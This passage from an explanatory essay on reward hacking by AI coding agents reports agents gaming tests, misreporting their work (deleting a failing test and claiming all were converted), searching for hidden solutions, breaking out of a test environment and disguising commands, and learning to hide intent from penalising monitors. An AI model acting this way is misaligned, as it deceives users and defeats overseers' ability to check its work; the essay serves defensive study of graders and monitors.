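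The order of discovery also depends on what is easy to notice. An average speedup of 18 times looks suspicious, whereas a false speedup of 1.2 times looks like the result of a good kernel. Published lists therefore probably overrepresent shortcuts with spectacular results, and they can't include any that escaped both the checks and the people reading the code.

The record does establish that passing a rule can be very weak evidence that a submission is sound. A submission can contain a kernel that never runs, run a kernel that does nothing, or do all the work but be timed incorrectly. Checking for a kernel's presence was not enough, whatever the model's reason for producing such code.

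### Agents that look for the answer elsewhere

In finished models, the pressure can come from a blocked shortcut instead of a training penalty. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested leading coding models on unseen problems in an environment designed to keep the official solution from leaking. Nearly every model tried to find the solution anyway. They looked first in the project's recorded history, then in the underlying storage of its version-control system, and then across the computer's files for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. The models differed in how often they tried and how far they went.

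None of these attempts could succeed, because the solution wasn't there. Jiang and colleagues count failed attempts as shortcuts, so these qualify under their definition, but not under one that requires a false pass. A developer who looked only at test results would have seen nothing wrong, since the models either solved the problems honestly or failed.

The sequence resembles a response to a defence more closely than anything in the GPU reports, because an agent tried another route when one produced nothing. A rule that matched commands for reading the project's history would have caught the first route but could have missed the other two. In all three, the agent looked for an existing answer outside the material it needed for the task. Logging the files an agent opens would detect this more reliably than matching the wording of its commands, though agents also have legitimate reasons to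 read old versions of a program.

Hardening the environment did not necessarily make the models more inclined to cheat. An agent has no need to try other routes once the first one leads to the solution, so an equally inclined model would show fewer routes in an ordinary environment. Gui found that the attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. That fits the prediction that shortcuts are most attractive where honest work is likely to fail, but agents also tend to spend longer on hard problems and so have more opportunity to explore the environment.

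Gui argues that the models learned this habit during training, in environments that did leak solutions, and that it is not a sign of intelligence. This is plausible, because looking for a solution would have earned rewards there, and a finished model cannot unlearn the habit when it is placed in a repaired environment. A proper test would compare models trained in leaky environments with otherwise similar models trained in sealed ones.

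### Misleading claims and weakened review in real sessions

Benchmarks give agents unusual problems and no user to answer to. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined about 8,600 real coding sessions to measure behaviour in ordinary work. Zhang did the study for Transluce, an organisation that studies AI systems. The sessions came from the public dataset SWE-chat and from Transluce's own use of coding agents. An LLM judge checked them for two kinds of behaviour.

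The first is overselling, which means making overconfident, misleading or false statements about the work. In one session, an agent converting a set of tests deleted one it couldn't get to work, then reported that it had converted them all. The other, which Zhang calls monitor evasion, is weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission, for instance by disabling tests or adding code to the main version of a project without approval. This is broader than evasion in the sense of lowering a detector's score, because it includes skipping a review altogether.

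The judge marked a case as severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent, if there was evidence of malicious intent, or if it had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into use. The table gives the share of sessions with severe cases.

| Sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

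Zhang's figure of about 2% for each behaviour therefore applies only to the public sessions. Across both collections, the rate is about 1.1% for each. The public sessions contained roughly 95 severe cases of monitor evasion, while Transluce's own sessions contained at most one.

At rates this low, false alarms could account for much of the total. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sessions as severe, about half of the monitor-evasion cases in SWE-chat would be mistakes. The same judge flagged almost none of Transluce's own sessions, so its false-alarm rate there must have been very low, although the public sessions may have been harder to judge. Zhang designed the procedure to avoid false alarms, especially in severe cases, which may have made it miss some real severe cases.

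The sessions don't show why the two collections differ so much. An agent can put unreviewed code into use only if the user has given it the necessary access, so part of the difference may come from how people set up their agents. The users, tasks and models may also have differed. Zhang likewise warns against using the data to compare models, because each model worked on a different set of sessions and these were not randomly assigned.

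A fair comparison would give every model the same tasks, and it would be useful because the choice of model can matter as much as the detector. Suppose a detector catches 90% of cheating. If a model cheats in 60% of runs, the detector misses cheating in 6% of all runs, but if the model cheats in 1% of runs, it misses cheating in only 0.1%. An average cheating rate can also hide differences between scenarios. In a test with 25 scenarios and equal numbers of runs in each, a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, and so does a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first model would be easy to guard against once the developer knew which scenario caused the problem, while the second would need monitoring in all of them.

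Zhang's rates also do not measure reward hacking in the narrow sense, because no grader was rewarding the agents and a misleading report can accompany honest code. But the deleted test shows how reward hacking and misleading reports overlap. A rule that compares test files before and after a session would have found the deletion, while only someone who also read the agent's report would have known that it misled the user.

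## Where the malware comparison fails and what developers can do instead

Antivirus companies can't change what malware authors want or what a successful attack is worth to them, but a developer who trains a coding agent sets the tasks, the grader and the reward, and decides whether a detector's results affect training. The history of signature-based malware detection is therefore a better guide to how pattern-matching detectors fail than to what developers can do about it.

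### Malware authors and trained agents

A malware author intends harm and still intends it after a scanner blocks one attempt, but an agent can learn a shortcut in training without any such intent. If deleting a test raises the reward, training makes deletion more common, whether or not the model has any notion of cheating. This difference mostly helps developers, because fixing the flaw that let the shortcut earn reward removes the pressure that produced it, while no antivirus company can make stolen passwords worthless. But it also leaves a monitor with less evidence, since an agent that learned a shortcut this way may have no plan to detect.

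The difference shrinks when an agent can reason about how it will be graded. In July 2026, during the ExploitGym benchmark, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Gans and Holden (2026) write in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that many agents already had the answers by unauthorised means, but kept attacking because they expected a check on how they had obtained them. OpenAI's grader did not check this. Hochberg adds that agents disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined, although OpenAI saw no effect on the logs its graders and monitors read. These agents behaved much like malware authors, but the incident doesn't show that training against a monitor caused this.

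Malware authors can also test new versions against a scanner in private until one passes. An agent in training usually has no copy of the detector and learns about it only through the reward. The developer can cut off that information, which helps as long as the agent can't find it elsewhere. The July agents read ExploitGym's paper and code to work out how OpenAI was scoring them, and Hochberg recommends that incident reports leave out details of monitors for this reason.

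If the verdict does enter the reward, training can search for a gap much faster than a person can. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run that generated over 100 million attempts in four weeks, more than 40 a second. An evasion that appears by chance once in a million attempts would turn up about a hundred times in such a run. As Hochberg points out, gradient-based training also shifts behaviour in the direction that raises the expected reward, whereas mutations arise whether or not they help an organism. A penalty can therefore create evasions as well as favour existing ones. How much this hurts the defender depends on what the detector measures, as the word-frequency and 22-feature penalties showed.

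Developers also have better records than antivirus companies, which see only the files that reach them. A developer can store every attempt, rerun the code months later with a new test, and return to an earlier version of the model if the test exposes a shortcut.

### Logging and the choice between versions

A detector used only for logging doesn't affect how the agent is trained, but it can still affect which version is released, because developers usually train several versions of a model and release one. Suppose version A cheats in 4% of attempts and the detector catches 90% of its cheating, while version B cheats in 10% of attempts and the detector catches 20%. The detector flags 3.6% of A's attempts and 2% of B's, so a developer who picks the version with fewer flags releases B, which cheats more often.

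This pressure is much weaker than the pressure from a training penalty. Hochberg's example of selection between versions is Meta, which privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, before releasing Llama 4. Choosing one of 27 models conveys less information than five yes-or-no answers, whereas a penalty can convey a verdict on every attempt. The pressure grows if the developer repeatedly compares flags, adjusts the training and starts again. The divergence test avoids this pressure by keeping one monitor out of both training and selection.

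### Repairing tasks before training

Developers' biggest advantage is that they can repair a task so that cheating earns no reward, but they must first find its flaws. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had three leading models attack 1,968 tasks from benchmarks in which agents work through a command line. The models saw each task's description but not the grader's code, and were told to pass without solving the task. An LLM judge classified 75% of the 4,848 passing runs as hacks. These runs came from 323 tasks, or 16% of the total. The researchers checked 49 of those tasks by hand and found no false alarms.

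Many tasks had several flaws. One required a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Some agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, some by running a dummy process, and some by replacing the program that reports the resolutions with one that prints the expected text. Blocking one of these hacks would not have stopped the other two.

Zhong and colleagues therefore repeat each repair in what they call a hacker-fixer loop. One model, the hacker, gets up to three attempts to pass without solving the task. If it succeeds, a second model, the fixer, changes the grader to block that hack. A third model, the solver, then attempts the task honestly, and the system discards the change if the solver fails. The loop ends when the hacker fails to find another hack or after ten rounds.

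The hacker can read the grader's code, which partly makes up for using a weaker model. In one GPU task, hackers with this access twice found they could raise their apparent speedup by slowing down the program they were compared against. One reached a false speedup of 93,862 times. Hackers without access did not find this hack in 49 attempts. Fixers can also share repairs between tasks that use the same grading code.

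Gemini 3 Flash was both hacker and fixer. Stronger models without access to the grader's code then attacked the repaired graders, sometimes with instructions for hacks that other teams had published. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Benchmark | Attack | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, published hacks | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | 76% | 0% |
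| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7, no hints | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, published hacks | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | 39% | 17% |

The KernelBench tasks share one grader, so every repair helped all of them. The researchers tested the result on a single task. Terminal Bench has separate tests for each task, and many published hacks still worked there. The KernelBench results are therefore a poor guide to a training set with thousands of different graders.

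### Isolated graders and weak tests

Isolating the grader from the agent's workspace can block a whole family of shortcuts. If a submission runs in the same process as the grader, it can change the clock or the function that compares answers. Moving these into a process that the submission can't alter stops the tampering however the agent writes its code. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites a project that ran a hacker-fixer loop in an isolated sandbox for the grader and cut Claude Opus 5's attack success on Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%. The drop reflects both isolation and repeated repair.

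Isolation doesn't help when the tests check too little. The two `if` statements in the median example would pass an isolated grader that used the same two lists. To measure this weakness, Rajan took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports with tests and official fixes, and had a model write patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan compared each passing patch with the official fix, usually by running both on six to twelve inputs, and called a task hackable if any of them behaved differently from the fix.

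With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks were hackable. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the same tests, the average over three runs was 57.8%. A hackability rate therefore means little unless developers also report which model was the attacker. A set of tasks that is safe for training one model may have many flaws that its successor can exploit.

A patch that behaves differently from the official fix may still be correct, because the bug report may leave some cases open. Counting only differences on inputs that the report describes lowers the two rates to 8.2% and 21.8%. The tasks also came from only two software projects. An attempt to cheat can also produce correct work. When Rajan withheld the official fix from Sonnet 5.5, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" matched that fix.

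Weak tests also let faulty work into training data. Rajan examined 873 passing runs from the data behind an open coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B. In 19.4% of them, the patch gave a different result from the official fix on a case in the bug report, and another model reviewing the patches judged 6.9% of them to be wrong. One patch recognised the test's random numbers and returned answers from a stored table. The effect on the trained model is less clear. Rajan cites an experiment on simple programming problems in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out tests.

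Language models are unreliable at repairing such tests by themselves. In Rajan's audit, the official fix failed 61.9% of the new tests they wrote. An LLM judge then decided whether the new tests blocked wrong patches. Rajan could check 61 of its positive verdicts by running the tests, and 30 were wrong. Developers can instead keep a new test only if the official fix passes it and the wrong patch fails it. This method produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the agent's training data.

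Manual repairs also leave some tasks hackable. Maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, but Rajan's attacker still found hacks for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version.

Making tests stricter can cause them to reject correct solutions. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver with a stored solution to save time, and the fixer blocked a legitimate way of loading compiled code that the stored solution didn't use. Rajan also cites an OpenAI audit which found that at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks rejected correct solutions. For the agent, a task that rejects correct work is unsolvable, and Hochberg's model predicts that a penalty will favour concealed cheating on unsolvable tasks.

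### The dispute over monitors in the reward

Since repairs leave some shortcuts working, developers still have to decide what to do when a monitor catches one. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers of monitoring, from probes of internal states to an investigative agent and human response. Hochberg reports that training attempts flagged by the company's misalignment monitors keep their rewards and stay in training, because OpenAI thinks that penalising them could select for concealment. On this view, a monitor is most valuable as evidence of which behaviour to investigate and which flaw to repair, and a drop in the number of flags remains informative.

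The drawback is that training keeps reinforcing shortcuts the monitor has caught until somebody repairs the task. OpenAI also gives up a benefit that penalties can bring at first. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues ran the experiment in which a penalised model eventually stopped revealing its intent. Hochberg notes that after limited training, the penalty had made the model more capable and better aligned. Baker and colleagues use the term "monitorability tax" for the performance a developer loses by avoiding such penalties.

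Keeping a monitor's evidence out of the reward also takes care. OpenAI accidentally let graders see models' written reasoning during some training, and later investigated the consequences. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* accepts that OpenAI's evidence rules out a huge and easily measured effect on the grader, but argues that OpenAI's tests could have missed a weaker effect that still made the reasoning much less useful for monitoring.

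OpenAI accepts some judgement of conduct in the reward, and is expanding its graders to judge how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. Hochberg notes that if those graders lower the reward for detected misbehaviour, they impose a penalty like the one in the theoretical model. The separate monitors would then remain good evidence only if agents that learned to fool the graders didn't also fool the monitors. In the experiments by Wong and colleagues, agents trained against one LLM judge also fooled three others.

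Developers who do train on a monitor's verdicts worry more about leaving cheating unpenalized. A shortcut that earns full reward will spread, and the model may learn to cheat elsewhere. The classifier penalty in Anthropic's experiment prevented both, at least for obvious hacks. For these developers, a large drop in cheating can justify losing some ability to detect the cheating that remains.

Developers who train a model against a monitor can no longer rely on that monitor to measure success, because fewer flags can mean better hiding. They may also lose other evidence. Hochberg describes an experiment that penalised language models for using particular words in their reasoning. The models kept the same method but described it in other words, even in cases they hadn't met in training. The experiment closely resembles using a text rule as a penalty. As safeguards, Hochberg suggests combining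 monitors that read the reasoning, the code changes and the results of unseen tests, and keeping another monitor out of training.

Gans and Holden help to locate the disagreement. In their economic model, the developer audits a random share of attempts and imposes a sanction when an audit finds misconduct. With people, limited wealth restricts the size of a fine, but an AI developer can write any sanction into the training objective. To deter misconduct, the share of attempts audited must be at least

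G ÷ (s × F),

where G is the gain from misconduct after the cost of concealing it, s is the chance that an audit still detects it after the concealment, and F is the sanction. The developer has to use whichever form of concealment makes this share largest. If G is 1, s is 0.5 and F is 20, auditing 10% of attempts is enough. If concealment lowers s to 0.05 at no extra cost, the developer must audit every attempt. If it lowers s to 0 and misconduct still pays, no sanction is large enough.

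The dispute is therefore largely about how far s falls once an agent adapts. For a rule that depends on a comment, s can fall close to zero when the agent stops writing the comment. For a test on a third list that the agent can't predict, s should stay high for hard-coded medians. Raising F also has drawbacks that this formula leaves out. Honest agents receive the larger penalty when there is a false alarm, and large penalties made some agents in the training experiments stop submitting useful code.

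In the model, stronger auditing deters some misconduct but gives agents that still cheat more reason to hide it, so audits can catch a smaller share of them. The audits must also be unpredictable. Rare audits with severe sanctions take few resources to run, but agents gain the most from predicting them, and the July agents searched for credentials largely to learn how the scorer worked.

### Where pattern detectors remain useful

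Pattern detectors work best where a missed variant does little harm and nothing rewards the agent for evading detection. One such use is triage, or choosing which runs to inspect more closely. Kim and colleagues' broad rules raised mostly false alarms, but they reduced the runs the LLM judge had to read to about 22% of the total. The developer should also send the judge a random sample of the unflagged runs. Without one, Jiang and colleagues would have missed thousands of emptied test files.

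Pattern-matching detectors can also identify known shortcuts. A failed hidden test shows that a solution is wrong, but not how it passed the visible tests. A matching rule can indicate the likely mechanism and the flaw that needs repair. This is particularly useful when many tasks share a grader. After Zhong and colleagues repaired KernelBench, the grader for its first task contained code from repairs to 13 other tasks, but no repair code written for the first task.

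Rules can also serve as regression checks, which test whether an old fault has returned. Each time developers change a grader, they can rerun known hacks to see whether any work again. Zhong and colleagues released 3,632 recorded hacks that developers could use for this. Rerunning a hack gives better evidence than searching for its text, but a text search takes little enough computation to run on every attempt by every new model. A match gives the developer a specific attempt to inspect, but finding no matches shows very little, especially if the developer has already used the same rule as a penalty.

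A few simple checks can safely affect the reward. For example, comparing a test file byte by byte with a saved copy detects any edit, however it is worded. Training can still push the agent towards hard-coded answers, which leave the test file untouched. Restoring the original tests before grading is even simpler, because editing a test then earns the agent nothing and the developer doesn't have to decide why the agent changed it.
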